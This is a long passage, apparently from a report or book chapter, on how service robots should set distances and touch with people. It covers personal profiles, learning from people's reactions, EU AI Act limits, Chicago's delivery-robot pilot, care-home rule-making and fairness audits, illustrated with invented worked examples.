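*S.E.A.G.R* (Hussain, Bhura and colleagues, 2026) describes a much simpler robot that greets people in public places such as conferences. It scans an attendee's badge, looks up the nationality they supplied and chooses a greeting, such as a bow for someone from Japan or an invitation to shake hands for someone from Germany. For anyone without a recognized badge, it nods, gives a spoken greeting and keeps a conservative distance. Like CARESSES, it does not infer culture from appearance. But it has no layer for individual preferences,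 so a German who dislikes handshakes would get the same invitation every time.

A camera also sorts the person's expression into relaxed, neutral, stressed or unknown. Emotion doesn't affect which greeting the robot uses, but it does affect the gesture's size and duration:

size = α × normal size

duration = β × normal duration

Both α and β are 1 for a relaxed person, 0.85 for a neutral or unknown expression and 0.65 for a stressed one. A stressed person therefore sees a smaller and briefer gesture. But because size and duration shrink by the same factor, the average speed of the robot's arms doesn't change. This adjustment won't help a person who is bothered by sudden movement.

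The robot greets anyone between 0.5 m and 2.5 m away, regardless of their nationality or emotion. It is designed to step back from anyone closer, although the prototype's listed motors move only its upper body. Hussain and colleagues relate these limits to Hall's social zone, but 0.5 m is only 4 cm outside his intimate zone.

They have not tested the robot with users, which they call its main limitation. They also warn that the camera may mistake a naturally tense face for distress, and that a namaste from a machine that doesn't look human may seem patronizing. Among other improvements, they propose letting attendees choose a greeting when they register. The robot would not need to know the nationality of anyone who chose one.

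A robot could instead set its distance according to a person's emotion. Bilen, Kivrak and colleagues (2024), in *Social Robot Navigation with Adaptive Proxemics Based on Emotions*, programmed a simulated robot to keep 0.5 m from a happy person, 1 m from a neutral one and 1.5 m from an angry one. In a survey of 70 people, respondents agreed that they want others further away when they are angry (3.98 out of 5), but were undecided whether closeness bothers them less when they are happy (3.14). They also wanted the robot to leave more room around children and older people.

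The survey used pictures and videos, and the researchers told the simulation which emotion to use, so the study does not show whether a robot could recognize anger in a corridor. But the answers suggest that a robot may reasonably leave more space when someone seems upset, and that it has little reason to come closer when someone smiles.

### Learning from behaviour

A robot can also learn from what a person does. If someone steps back and then stays put, the new gap is a rough reading of their comfort distance. The robot combines each reading with its current estimate and gives more weight to whichever is more certain.

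Take an invented case. The robot starts from an estimate of 0.80 m, with a standard deviation of 0.25 m because people differ. Its readings have an error of 0.20 m. To be careful, it keeps to the 95% upper estimate, a distance that it calculates is enough with 95% probability:

0.80 + 1.645 × 0.25 ≈ 1.21 m

The person it meets needs 1.30 m, so the robot comes 9 cm too close. The person steps back, and suppose the robot correctly reads 1.30 m. The weight on the reading is

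0.25² ÷ (0.25² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.61

The new estimate is 0.80 + 0.61 × (1.30 − 0.80) ≈ 1.105 m. The uncertainty also shrinks, to about 0.156 m, and the new limit is

1.105 + 1.645 × 0.156 ≈ 1.36 m

At the second meeting the person has enough room. Someone who needs only 0.80 m also benefits, because one accurate reading lowers the robot's limit for them from 1.21 m to 1.06 m, which makes it easier to pass.

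With this method, the robot's first pass is too close for the unusual person. The robot could have avoided this by starting at 1.30 m, 9 cm further from everyone, but someone else will need 1.50 m. The second pass may also be too close, because with an error of 0.20 m, the reading has about a 31% chance of falling below 1.20 m. A designer can reduce this risk by having the robot widen the gap immediately whenever the person steps back and narrow it only after several calm passes.

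A person who stays calm as the robot passes, however, may have had no room to step back or may not have noticed it. If the robot treats such passes as comfortable, it will come closer each time until it startles someone. Even when the person is attentive and free to move, the robot can find exactly where discomfort begins only by causing some. Eye-tracking might give an earlier warning, though an ambiguous one.

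Learning also requires the robot to recognize the person next time and to detect when the situation has changed. A patient who accepted 0.7 m while sitting up may want 1.3 m when lying down after an operation. The robot should learn from that patient's own reactions, since the distance other people keep from the patient may reflect prejudice. The CARESSES trial couldn't test this kind of learning because its robots stayed where staff had put them.

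### Sorting someone into the wrong group

A robot that uses profiles needs to put each person in the right group. In the invented corridor example, group A has the same average and spread as the starting estimate above, so a limit of 1.21 m leaves 5% of its members uncomfortable. Group B, perhaps people with wheelchairs or walking frames, averages 1.20 m with a standard deviation of 0.30 m. If the robot mistakes a member of group B for a member of group A, the chance of discomfort is

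1 − Φ((1.21 − 1.20) ÷ 0.30) ≈ 49%

With the correct limit of 1.69 m, it would have been 5%. The opposite mistake is much less serious, because a member of group A who gets 1.69 m is almost certain to be comfortable, though the robot may have to wait for them to move.

If the robot missorts a share e of group B, the group's discomfort rate is about

5% + 44% × e

If the robot missorts one in five members of group B, 14% of the group is uncomfortable, compared with 22% under a single limit of 1.43 m for everybody. Sorting remains better for group B than that single limit until the robot missorts nearly four in ten of its members. It is always worse for group B than giving everyone 1.69 m.

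Profiles can therefore be worth using when the relevant feature is easy to see, as a wheelchair is. But the average error rate doesn't show who is misjudged. A robot that looks for wheelchairs and walking frames will miss a person whose poor balance isn't visible, and will do so every day. When the robot is unsure, it should use the wider limit, because mistaking B for A is the more harmful error.

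### What a robot may infer under the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, restricts what a robot may infer from people's bodies. Its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that breach them can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for smaller companies).

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act bans systems that categorize individuals from biometric data, such as facial images, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It makes exceptions for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets and for categorizing biometric data in law enforcement. Neither exception would cover a hospital robot that guessed visitors' race from their faces to decide how far away from them to stay.

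The list does not mention ethnic origin or nationality, so a manufacturer might argue that its robot infers only whether someone is Japanese, but this would be risky because the software would probably use the same facial features it would use to guess race. Even where the ban does not apply, Annex III, point 1(b), classifies biometric categorization by sensitive or protected attributes as high-risk. Recital 54 links these attributes to the special categories in EU data protection law, which include ethnic origin and health but not age or sex.

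Article 3(40) excludes categorization that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. If a robot can ask people, or keep the same distance from everyone, it would be hard to show that it needs to guess their ethnicity. Nationality read from a badge is not biometric data, so the ban does not cover the greeting robot's lookup. It probably does not cover a guess based on clothing either, though such a guess may be just as stereotyped.

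Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, unless the purpose is medical or related to safety. A hospital is the porter's workplace, so a robot that infers stress from the porter's face needs one of those reasons. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret the exception narrowly and do not accept general monitoring of stress at work. Relying on it for comfort alone would therefore be unwise, although a manufacturer could cite machinery law, which treats psychological stress as a safety matter.

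The ban on emotion inference doesn't protect a visitor who is neither working nor studying there. Systems that infer emotions are still high-risk under Annex III, point 1(c), and Article 50(3) requires their operators to inform the people exposed to them. The main exception to that duty is for systems the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime.

Recital 18 allows simpler methods. It doesn't count pain or fatigue as emotions, and it also excludes the mere detection of obvious expressions, gestures or movements, unless the system uses them to infer emotions. A robot may therefore stop washing a patient who shows signs of pain. It may also keep a greater distance when someone steps back, as long as it doesn't label the person as afraid, which would do little to help it set the distance.

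Data protection law also applies. A stored cultural identity may reveal ethnic origin, and a record that someone needs extra room because of a walking frame reveals health information. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation forbids processing such data without explicit consent or another listed ground. CARESSES also planned to store information about users' relatives, including their names and where they live, and its designers recognized this as a privacy problem. A robot that only needs a distance could store "1.3 m" without the reason.

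### People without a profile

Bystanders have given the robot no answers, profile or history. A robot that has learned to pass the porter at 0.5 m has no such information about the visitor walking beside the porter, so it needs a separate limit for each of them. If it can't tell which is which, it should treat both as strangers. Otherwise it could apply the porter's limit to the visitor, who never accepted that distance.

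The hospital could build profiles of visitors by recognizing their faces on each visit, but it would then be collecting biometric data about people who came to see a relative, only to save the robot a few seconds. A cautious default avoids this. The robot can still adapt within a single encounter by giving more room to a person who steps back, then deleting the reading once they have gone. Each visit then starts from the default, which causes little trouble because the default is wide enough for most people.

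Frequent visitors could carry a card that transmits only a distance. The card should not display the setting, for the same reason gamers distrusted visible badges. No one should need a card to get ordinary protection. If the robot kept 1.2 m from cardholders and 0.6 m from everyone else, the people who knew least about the system would get less room.

### Why injury limits should stay fixed

A personal setting records what someone finds comfortable. It contains no information about how easily their bones break or how quickly the robot can brake. The robot should therefore combine it with the injury limit so that the more protective figure always applies:

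distance = the larger of d_injury and d_person

force = the smaller of F_injury and F_person

Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s, takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s². It travels 0.3 m before it starts braking and another 0.25 m while braking, so it needs 0.55 m to stop. A porter who is happy with a gap of 0.4 m should still get at least 0.55 m when the robot is heading towards them at that speed. The robot has to slow down before it can come closer.

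A person's own judgment of how much force is safe can be dangerously wrong. Diabetes can damage the nerves in the feet, so a patient may feel no pain from a pressure that injures the skin. If a washing robot learned to press harder when that patient didn't complain, it would increase the force on the person least able to notice the harm. The robot may use less force for someone who is sensitive, but it should use more only if a clinical assessment shows that the patient can safely tolerate it.

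E²-CARE and the EU's Machinery Regulation both prevent personal settings from changing safety limits. Fixed limits also reduce the harm when the robot mistakes one person for another. If it mistakes a frail visitor for the porter, the visitor may be uncomfortable, but the robot still has room to stop.

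## Letting the people affected agree on the rules

A porter who tells the robot to keep 0.5 m away has chosen a distance for one person. But some rules apply to everyone, such as who goes first at a doorway or whether robots may use the main corridor at all, so individual settings can't decide them. The people affected can still have a say, either by working things out with the robot on the spot, which takes a few seconds, or by agreeing on a rule beforehand, which may take months.

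### Who goes first at a doorway

Suppose a robot and a visitor reach opposite sides of a door wide enough for only one of them. The robot slows down and shows where it is going with a light, a sound or a turn of its body. The visitor walks on, hesitates or steps aside. This is a negotiation only if the robot's next move depends on what the visitor did, so a robot that beeps and drives on regardless has only given a warning.

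If the robot always waits to let the visitor through, a polite visitor may wait too, and neither will move. The robot therefore needs a way to end the standoff, such as signalling again and moving off slowly after three seconds.

Always waiting also fails at a busy door. If people arrive at random, with λ of them per second, and the robot needs a gap of g seconds to get through, its average wait is

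(e^(λg) − 1) ÷ λ − g

Suppose the robot needs a 6-second gap between people. If nobody makes way for it, its average wait is about 2 seconds when one person passes every 10 seconds, 32 seconds when one passes every 2 seconds, and more than six minutes when one passes every second. The robot could instead ask for a turn after waiting 20 seconds, and go only if someone stops to let it through. The hospital would have to choose the 20 seconds in advance, so even a negotiation on the spot depends partly on an existing rule.

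### Leniency towards robots

People may forgive a robot for bad manners they would resent in a person. Joosse, Lohse and colleagues (2021), in *Making Appearances*, tested this by sending either a 1.4 m tall robot or a member of their team to stand too close to 85 people, most of them recruited at the University of Amsterdam. Each participant stood searching a "Where's Waldo" poster for five figures, two of which the researchers had removed so that nobody could finish early. After a minute, the robot or person approached from the right at 0.4 or 1.0 m/s, aiming for the participant's intimate zone.

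Two coders watched the videos and scored three kinds of reaction from 1 to 5: negative emotion, such as looking anxious; positive emotion, such as a pleasant expression; and physical avoidance, such as stepping away. The combined score averaged 11.26 out of 15 for the person and 9.71 for the robot. Approach speed made no significant difference.

Joosse and colleagues suggest that people hold robots to a lower standard, much as they excuse young children who don't yet know the rules. That is possible, but participants also showed less positive emotion towards the robot, so they may have reacted less to it in general. The sound of the robot's motors also gave them some warning, while the team members wore quiet shoes. Physical avoidance did not differ between the robot and the team members. Stepping back is the most useful sign of discomfort for a robot that passes strangers, so the experiment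 gives a hospital no reason to let robots come closer than people do.

The result is also tentative because the experiment had too few participants. Joosse and colleagues calculated that they would have needed 136 for a reliable test, and they describe the conclusions they drew from an earlier analysis of the same experiment as premature.

### Sounds that signal intent

The motor noise led to a second experiment, in which a robot drove up to people who knew it was coming. The experiment involved 98 people at the University of Twente, and the analysis included 80 of them. Each met one of two robots, 78 cm or 163 cm tall. The robot played a sound based on a car engine, and the volume either rose and fell to signal the robot's movement or stayed constant. The robot either changed speed gradually, by 0.1 m/s each second, or started and stopped abruptly.

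People rated the robot with the varying sound as more likeable and intelligent, and its sound as more helpful for anticipating what it would do (3.35 out of 5, against 2.73 for the constant sound). They did not feel detectably safer with it, but they felt somewhat safer with the shorter robot.

Gradual braking had no detectable effect, which is surprising because it gave people far more time to see that the robot was stopping. From its top speed of 0.69 m/s, the gradual robot began to slow down this far from its stopping point:

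0.69² ÷ (2 × 0.1) ≈ 2.4 m

It took almost 7 seconds to stop, while the abrupt one took half a second. People may find it hard to judge a small change in the speed of something coming straight at them, but a fading sound is easy to notice.

Joosse and colleagues conclude that robots can soften the effect of breaking a social norm by communicating their intentions. Their second experiment supports the narrower claim that a varying sound improved an acceptable approach. Participants rated the robot's final distance close to the middle of a scale from "too little" to "too much", so the experiment doesn't show whether the sound would make up for coming too close. It also had too few participants for the eight combinations it compared, and would have needed at least 184.

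### When people always step aside

If a robot never stops for anyone, people soon learn to step aside because it will hit them if they don't. Its records then show only smooth passes, which its owner may mistake for a sign that everyone is content. A porter who waits 3 seconds for the robot 60 times a shift loses three minutes that he never agreed to give up.

The hospital can test whether a robot negotiates by checking what it does when a person stays put. A member of staff could stand in a doorway at various times of day and record whether the robot waits, backs up or edges forward. People also need to know that it will stop. If a robot gives no sign that it will yield, a visitor will move out of its way just as they would for one that wouldn't yield.

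Staff may gladly let a robot carrying blood go first, so a robot that usually goes first isn't necessarily imposing on them. The hospital should worry if the same people always step aside or if the robot learns from their behaviour. If its software counts every smooth pass as a success, the robot will gradually yield less, because passes are smoothest when people step aside early.

Josh Robertson, a Chicago resident, told WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago’s food delivery robots* (2026) that when his family first saw a delivery robot, from their window, it seemed futuristic. Their amusement wore off the first time they had to step out of a robot's way on the sidewalk.

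### Asking before touch

A robot can offer someone more room by slowing down or moving over, but it has to ask before touching them, because even the first contact may be unwelcome. When a patient needs washing, the robot should name the action and the part of the body, such as "May I wash your left arm now?" It should then wait for an answer and treat silence as a refusal. It should also stop when the patient pulls away, even if the patient agreed a moment earlier.

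Asking before every stroke of the sponge would be tiresome, so a patient could agree to the whole wash and have the robot ask again only before it moves to a more private part of the body. Someone who can't speak could agree on a hand signal with a nurse beforehand. If a patient can't understand the question, they can't consent, and the people responsible for their care should decide.

### How Chicago let robots onto its sidewalks

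Robertson and his family could step aside for one robot, but it was up to the city to decide whether robots should be on the sidewalk. In July 2022, Mayor Lori Lightfoot introduced an ordinance to let small robots deliver food on Chicago's sidewalks and crosswalks (City of Chicago, *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council*, 2022). The head of the transportation department wanted to find out whether robots could replace car trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". The City Council approved the pilot that year.

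Most residents had little reason to notice at the time. Coco Robotics began working in two wards in late 2024, and Serve Robotics launched 50 robots across much of the North and West Sides in September 2025, according to the GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. Together, the companies had about 100 robots in the city.

Robertson started a petition to pause the programme until the city had released its findings on safety and disability access, held a public hearing and set clear rules. By 8 December 2025, more than 2,350 people had signed and over 350 had submitted incident reports, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). By March 2026, about 3,700 had signed. The two city departments responsible said they were monitoring the effects on safety and sidewalk use.

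Not every neighbourhood seemed troubled. Bill Conway, alderman for the 34th Ward, which was one of the first to have the robots, told Axios that his office had received only a handful of questions. People there may not have minded the robots, or few of them may have thought to contact an alderman.

### The 1st Ward's refusal

Coco and Serve wanted to expand across the 1st Ward, which includes Wicker Park and Logan Square. Alderman Daniel La Spata held an online meeting with residents and both companies on 2 February 2026. Residents asked about accessibility, pedestrian safety and the data the robots collect, according to Futurism's *You've Been Served*. His office then sent out an online survey, and almost 500 residents answered it, according to Block Club Chicago's *Why Many Chicagoans Are Saying No To More Delivery Robots*.

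In his 10 February newsletter, *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward*, La Spata (2026) announced that 83.7% of respondents strongly disagreed with further expansion and that "neither company will be expanding further into the ward". He did not ask Coco to leave the small area it already served east of Wood Street. Popular Science later overstated this as a temporary ban on operating in the ward.

The survey was not a random sample. Chicago has about 2.7 million people in 50 wards, so an average ward has roughly 54,000 residents, and fewer than one in 100 of them answered. People who dislike robots had more reason to take part. The odds of strong disagreement among respondents were

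83.7 ÷ 16.3 ≈ 5.1

If strong opponents made up only half the ward, they would therefore have had to be about five times as likely to answer as everyone else. That is possible after a heated meeting and a petition, but it would be quite a large imbalance. The result is good evidence that many residents objected, but weaker evidence of how many.

The survey also left out people who use the ward's sidewalks but live elsewhere, such as restaurant workers. La Spata announced only a single percentage, so readers can't tell whether wheelchair users answered differently from other residents, though disability access was one of the main complaints.

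Neither the meeting nor the survey produced a comfort limit. Residents could only accept or reject more robots, and they rejected them. They had no option to accept robots that kept 1.5 m away or stopped whenever a person approached. In the part of the ward where Coco still operates, its robots did not have to leave any more room than before.

### What the city and its wards could enforce

The city's power comes from permits. The ordinance forbids companies to run sidewalk robots without a permit or outside the zones set by the permit rules. But it puts two city departments in charge of the pilot, so La Spata's refusal seems to depend more on political influence than on a formal veto. The pilot ends after May 2027 unless the City Council acts, so companies that want its approval have good reason not to defy one of its members. Hoodline's *Chicago Alderman Blocks Delivery Robot Expansion After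 Backlash* (2026) similarly attributes the aldermen's leverage to the council's oversight of permits.

An informal refusal can last only as long as the alderman and the companies stick to it. La Spata was still questioning the robots' safety in March 2026, after two of them had crashed into bus shelters in other wards within a week. "What do our residents gain?" he asked, according to GovTech. In the 6th Ward, Serve held an event with Alderman Will Hall on 2 June. Nearly 100 people came to meet the robots and ask questions, and there were free meals from local restaurants, according to the company's own account in *“Free Lunch on the Robots” Comes to Chicago’s 6th Ward*. Such an event can inform people, but attending it doesn't mean they agree to have robots outside their homes.

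Delivery robots were still running in Chicago in September 2026, when several of Coco's blocked a sidewalk. The company told ABC7 Chicago (*Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk*, 2026) that a deployment error had made several robots leaving their station reroute at the same time. It apologized and said it had fixed the routing and added safeguards.

Two Californian cities used more formal measures. Restaurant Business' *California city presses pause on food delivery robots* reports that Glendale's council voted 3–2 for a moratorium that required Serve to pause its robots while officials learned more about their effects. Culver City approved a one-year pilot in August 2026, in which robots operate under service agreements, according to Culver City Crossroads' *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots* (2026). Such an agreement could specify how much room a robot must leave for pedestrians,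 and the city could enforce it as a contract.

### Working out the rules of a care home

A care home is small enough for researchers to ask people about each thing a robot will do. Zhong and Schmiedel did this in a Swiss nursing home where a robot would take residents to therapy. In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, they went through the robot's six tasks, from receiving the assignment to handing the resident over to the therapist. For each task, people first said what mattered to them, then picked the three most important values from 14 cards, which included autonomy, calmness, privacy and safety.

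Two 90-minute group discussions followed. Five care workers, three therapists and a bystander took part in one. In the other, three residents watched a real robot demonstrate what it might do, with a care worker present. The care worker's presence may have helped the residents feel at ease, but it may also have made it harder for them to criticize the staff's plans. The relatives took part only in interviews.

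The journey back from therapy caused one of the clearest disagreements. Some residents wanted to return to their rooms alone. One did not want to tell the robot where to go, and another was reluctant to burden it. A caregiver put safety first, objecting that some residents can't judge the danger and that staff may not be able to find them afterwards.

People also disagreed about what the robot should know for conversation. Residents were willing to let it know about their hobbies and old jobs so that it could chat with them on the way. All three relatives opposed giving it information about the family. A bystander thought it would be unsettling if the robot already knew things nobody had told it, and suggested that it learn them by talking to people.

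Zhong and Schmiedel turned the disagreements into proposed rules:

| Disagreement | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| A resident refuses therapy | The robot explains the benefits, accepts a refusal and tells staff |
| A resident wants to return alone | The robot may try to negotiate, then accepts the decision and tells staff |
| Personal topics in conversation | The robot raises them only if the resident does, and steers away from sensitive ones such as family |
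| A resident seems unwell | The robot asks for consent before sharing health information with caregivers |

The rule on therapy has the strongest support, because every group agreed that the resident should have the final say. The other rules are the researchers' attempts to reconcile what people told them. Nobody voted on these rules, and the residents and relatives never met to negotiate them.

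The rules also leave some of the conflict for staff to resolve. If a resident refuses therapy, a therapist may come to the door a few minutes later, because the robot reported the refusal so that staff could intervene. That may be good care, but it means the refusal applies only to the robot. The last rule could be dangerous in an emergency, since a resident who has collapsed can't consent to a call for help. A home that adopted it would need an exception for emergencies.

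### Conditions for a fair agreement

People can accept a rule they dislike if they had a fair chance to influence it. They first need notice while they can still change the outcome. Chicago's council approved its pilot more than two years before Coco's robots appeared, so residents who first learned of the pilot by encountering a robot had missed the decision. The 1st Ward did better by holding its meeting before the companies expanded. In a hospital, useful notice would include the robot's width, speed and route, so that people have something specific to object to.

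The people who take part should include those with the most at stake. An online survey misses residents who don't use the internet, and an evening meeting misses a porter who works nights. In the care home, five of the 23 participants were residents, although the robot would affect them most. A hospital could reserve places for patients and wheelchair users, visit people who can't leave their beds and publish each group's answers separately. Even then, a few representatives can't speak for everyone like them. Two residents, for example, disagreed about whether the robot should be allowed to enter after knocking.

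People must also be able to refuse. Customers in Chicago can opt out of robot delivery in the ordering app, according to Hoodline, but pedestrians can't opt out of meeting a robot that is delivering someone else's order. In the care home, a resident who refuses the robot should still be able to walk to therapy with a person. If the home has cut the staff who used to do this, the resident must choose between the robot and no therapy, and agreeing to the robot means very little. Meta's original always-on boundary is hard to call an agreed norm for the same reason, since users could not refuse it.

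Finally, people need a chance to reconsider once they have lived with the robots. Chicago's experimental permits last two years and are supposed to be non-renewable. But when Coco's permit was about to expire in May 2025, an alderman proposed renewing it for two more years and allowing advertising on the robots. McDevitt (2025), in *License and Consumer Protection committee to consider renewal of permit*, quotes a city spokesperson who said the company and the city needed more time to test the business. That may have been reasonable, since the robots had been on the streets for only about six months. But the deadline did not require anyone to ask pedestrians what they thought.

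A review needs evidence as well as a date. Coco and Serve send monthly reports to the city, according to WBEZ Chicago, and the city has added a category for robot complaints to its 311 service line. The petitioners asked the city to release its information on safety and accessibility. A hospital could publish the number of complaints and step-backs each month and say in advance what number would lead it to change the rule, so that people who want to keep the robots can't describe whatever figures come in as encouraging.

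### When a majority votes away a minority's comfort

Even a vote that meets all these conditions can leave a minority badly off. In the invented building, 80% of people are in group A, whose comfort distances average 0.80 m, and 20% are in group B, whose distances average 1.20 m. Suppose everyone votes for whichever of two limits is closer to their own comfort distance. The median, about 0.86 m, then beats any other distance. A wider limit would lose because the half of the voters who want 0.86 m or less would vote against it, along with anyone just above the median.

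At 0.86 m, the robot comes too close for 41% of group A and 87% of group B. The result would be the same even if every member of group B had received notice, attended the meeting and voted, because each person's vote has the same weight however badly they need more room.

Bargaining can sometimes work better. If people in group A care much more about prompt meals than about an extra 30 cm, they might accept a wider gap in return for group B's support for more deliveries at mealtimes. This works only if group B has something to offer and group A is willing to bargain even though it could outvote group B.

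Majorities can also be too cautious. In the 1st Ward, most respondents opposed any expansion, and residents who wanted the deliveries lost out. Serve's fleet manager told WBEZ that a burrito would otherwise arrive by car or truck, which brings its own risks for pedestrians. Limiting robots to protect people on the sidewalk may therefore expose them to more traffic when they cross the road.

One way to protect a minority from being outvoted is to put some protections beyond the vote, as a constitution does for basic rights. A robot's controller does something similar when it treats an injury limit as a hard constraint that no personal setting can override. A hospital could set a minimum distance and use the distance people vote for only if it is larger.

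With a floor of 1.2 m, the vote for 0.86 m would have no effect. Discomfort would fall from 87% to 50% in group B and from 41% to about 5% in group A. Raising the floor to 1.69 m would reduce discomfort in group B to 5% too, but it would leave almost nothing for people to decide, and the robot might be unable to use the corridor.

The guaranteed minimum should therefore cover what people need to use the building at all. It should include limits on injury and the right to refuse touch. A hospital could also guarantee that a wheelchair user never has to reverse for a robot, whatever the robot is carrying. People could then vote on the robots' hours, routes and sounds, and on any distance beyond the minimum.

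Someone still has to set the minimum protections. Lawmakers and courts can set some of them through disability and safety law, which the people in one building can't vote away. For the rest, the hospital could require that nobody weaken a protection without the consent of the group it serves. That veto needs limits too, or it could deprive other patients of help. For example, wheelchair users might be able to block a narrower gap in the main corridor, but not the delivery of meals to patients who can't get out of bed.

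## Checking who bears the cost of each approach

To find out whether its robots treat wheelchair users well, a hospital has to record what each group of people puts up with and compare the groups. Giving wheelchair users a veto over the gap in the main corridor isn't enough, because the robots might keep the agreed distance and still park in front of the lift every morning.

### An audit of four costs

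The audit should cover the groups most likely to differ, such as wheelchair users, people with walking frames, blind people, children, staff, and patients in bed. An observer in the corridor and a few short interviews can provide four measures for each group.

For the discomfort rate, the observer counts people who step back from the robot or say afterwards that it came too close.

The failure rate includes people the robot doesn't detect and people it can't serve. According to Carnegie Mellon University, customers with mobility disabilities often need someone to bring food to the door or even put it on the counter, and a sidewalk robot can't climb stairs or take a lift. In *The robots occupying our sidewalks*, Girma, who is deaf-blind, describes trying to order from a delivery robot through an app that didn't work with her phone's screen reader.

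Delay is the time people lose waiting for the robot to get out of the way or to deliver what it is carrying.

The last measure is what someone has to do or reveal to be protected. That might be nothing, or it might be carrying a card, disclosing a disability or going to three evening meetings.

Complaints are a poor substitute for observation. In Santa Monica, where Coco runs 50 to 100 robots, the official in charge says complaints about them are infrequent, according to Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026). But on the Northern Arizona University campus, researchers recorded 40 dangerous near-misses between robots and pedestrians in five days, and the robots caused most of them, Policy Options reports. The two places may differ, but few of those near-misses would have been reported to an official if nobody had been watching. Observers also miss people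 who now avoid the corridor, so the hospital should interview people away from the robots' routes as well.

The audit should list whose measurements each limit is based on, since biased data can bias the limit. This happened with the pain limits, which were based on samples with more men than women.

Someone must also act on the results. The San Diego Accessibility Advisory Board's *Ensuring Equitable and Accessible Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles in San Diego* (2026) calls for similar checks on driverless taxis. It recommends that wheelchair users wait no longer than other passengers, that the operator report disability complaints every year, and that the city conduct regular audits and have a way to enforce the operator's commitments.

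### How many people the audit needs

Wheelchair users may be a small share of the people in a building, so an audit can easily miss a difference that affects them. One way to estimate the sample needed is Cohen's h, a measure of the gap between two rates. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, use it to compare how often software misses different kinds of pedestrian. For rates p₁ and p₂,

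h = 2 × (arcsin √p₁ − arcsin √p₂)

For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

n = 15.7 ÷ h²

| Discomfort rates in the two groups | h | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 41% and 87% | 1.01 | 16 |
| 5% and 15% | 0.34 | 130 |
| 5% and 10% | 0.19 | 420 |

The first row uses the rates that resulted from the majority vote for 0.86 m, so sixteen wheelchair users would be enough to detect a rule that bad. Checking whether a good rule is twice as hard on wheelchair users as on everyone else would take hundreds of them. If the hospital has plenty of data on the larger group, it needs about half as many people from the smaller one, for example 66 instead of 130.

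Watching the same people repeatedly helps less than it seems to. If 20 wheelchair users each meet the robot ten times, and any two reactions from the same person have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 passes are worth only

200 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 36

independent ones. A clean record can mislead as well. If none of the 20 people is uncomfortable, the true rate for wheelchair users could still be as high as 14%. With a group this small, the hospital should publish that upper figure instead of announcing that it found no problem, and treat each person's account as evidence in its own right.

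### The three approaches compared

The invented corridor, which is 2.4 m wide and allows a gap of at most 1.3 m, gives a rough idea of what an audit would find. Group B is again a fifth of the people. The table treats every limit as a hard constraint and assumes that personalization misclassifies one in five members of group B as group A.

| Approach | Uncomfortable in A | Uncomfortable in B | People the robot must wait for | Effort or disclosure |
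|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious default of 1.69 m | under 0.1% | 5% | all | none |
| Personalization, 1.21 m or 1.69 m | 5% | 14% | 16% | the robot has to identify a wheelchair or frame |
| Majority vote, 0.86 m | 41% | 87% | none | voting, and often attending meetings |
| Vote with a floor of 1.2 m | 5% | 50% | none | the same |

If each wait lasts 20 seconds and the robot meets six people during a delivery, the default adds two minutes, personalization adds about 19 seconds on average, and neither vote adds any time. So the rule that is most comfortable for people in the corridor makes the patient wait longest for lunch.

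That delay and the trouble caused for people who need a robot close to them are the main objections to a cautious default. The best reply is that the hospital can measure and reduce both problems, for instance through the exception for patients who have accepted hands-on help. The default is also the only approach that protects people without requiring them to do anything.

Personalization favours people the system knows or can classify accurately. Strangers can still get the wide default, so this objection doesn't apply to anyone the robot recognizes as unknown. But the default doesn't help someone the robot has confidently put in the wrong group, which is why B's discomfort rises to 14% in the table.

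Negotiation favours people who have time and can make themselves heard. *Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk* (Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues, 2021) describes how long it took blind activists in Seattle to get a hearing about rental bikes left across pavements. They spoke at council meetings, and city staff promised to work with them but then didn't respond. After the activists went to the local news, officials invited them to a meeting, where the organizers asked for questions handwritten on cards. One activist publicly demanded that people be allowed to speak instead.

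The measures they won are also the best reply to the charge. In 2019 Seattle audited bike parking every quarter, penalized companies for badly parked bikes, and spent permit fees on parking spaces. People who use the pavement can point out a problem that nobody has been measuring, whereas a default or a profile can only adjust what a designer has already thought of.

### A blocked curb ramp in Pittsburgh

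In October 2019, the University of Pittsburgh was testing delivery robots from Starship Technologies. Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student in engineering who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue behind other people when she saw a robot in the curb ramp on the far side. She expected it to move by the time she got there, but it stayed about three inches from the edge as the walk signal was ending. She drove up the sloping side of the ramp to reach the sidewalk, which gave her a painful jolt and could have left her stuck.

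She wrote on Twitter that the robot had trapped her on the road. Less than two hours later the university paused the tests, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). Starship apologized and blamed a mapping error, since its robots were supposed to wait behind the ramp. After watching video from the robot, the company issued a new statement without an apology, saying she had travelled past the robot without stopping (The Pitt News' *Starship issues new statement after reviewing footage of viral incident*).

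The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Ackerman had said from early on that she got past the robot, and she replied that a person can be trapped and still get past, because the robot was in the way and forced her to change her path. The video could show whether she stopped, but not the jolt she felt or what it was like to look for a way off the road as the signal changed. If Starship counted only people who stopped, it would have recorded this encounter as a success.

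Two other people also had complaints. Heather Tomko, another wheelchair user at the university, had been stuck behind a robot in the middle of the pavement that same day. The Spoon also mentions Alisa Grishman, who had reported a similar problem earlier that month. Starship said it had tested its robots with three disability organizations, but two mainly serve blind people. A robot that a guide dog can avoid may still block a wheelchair.

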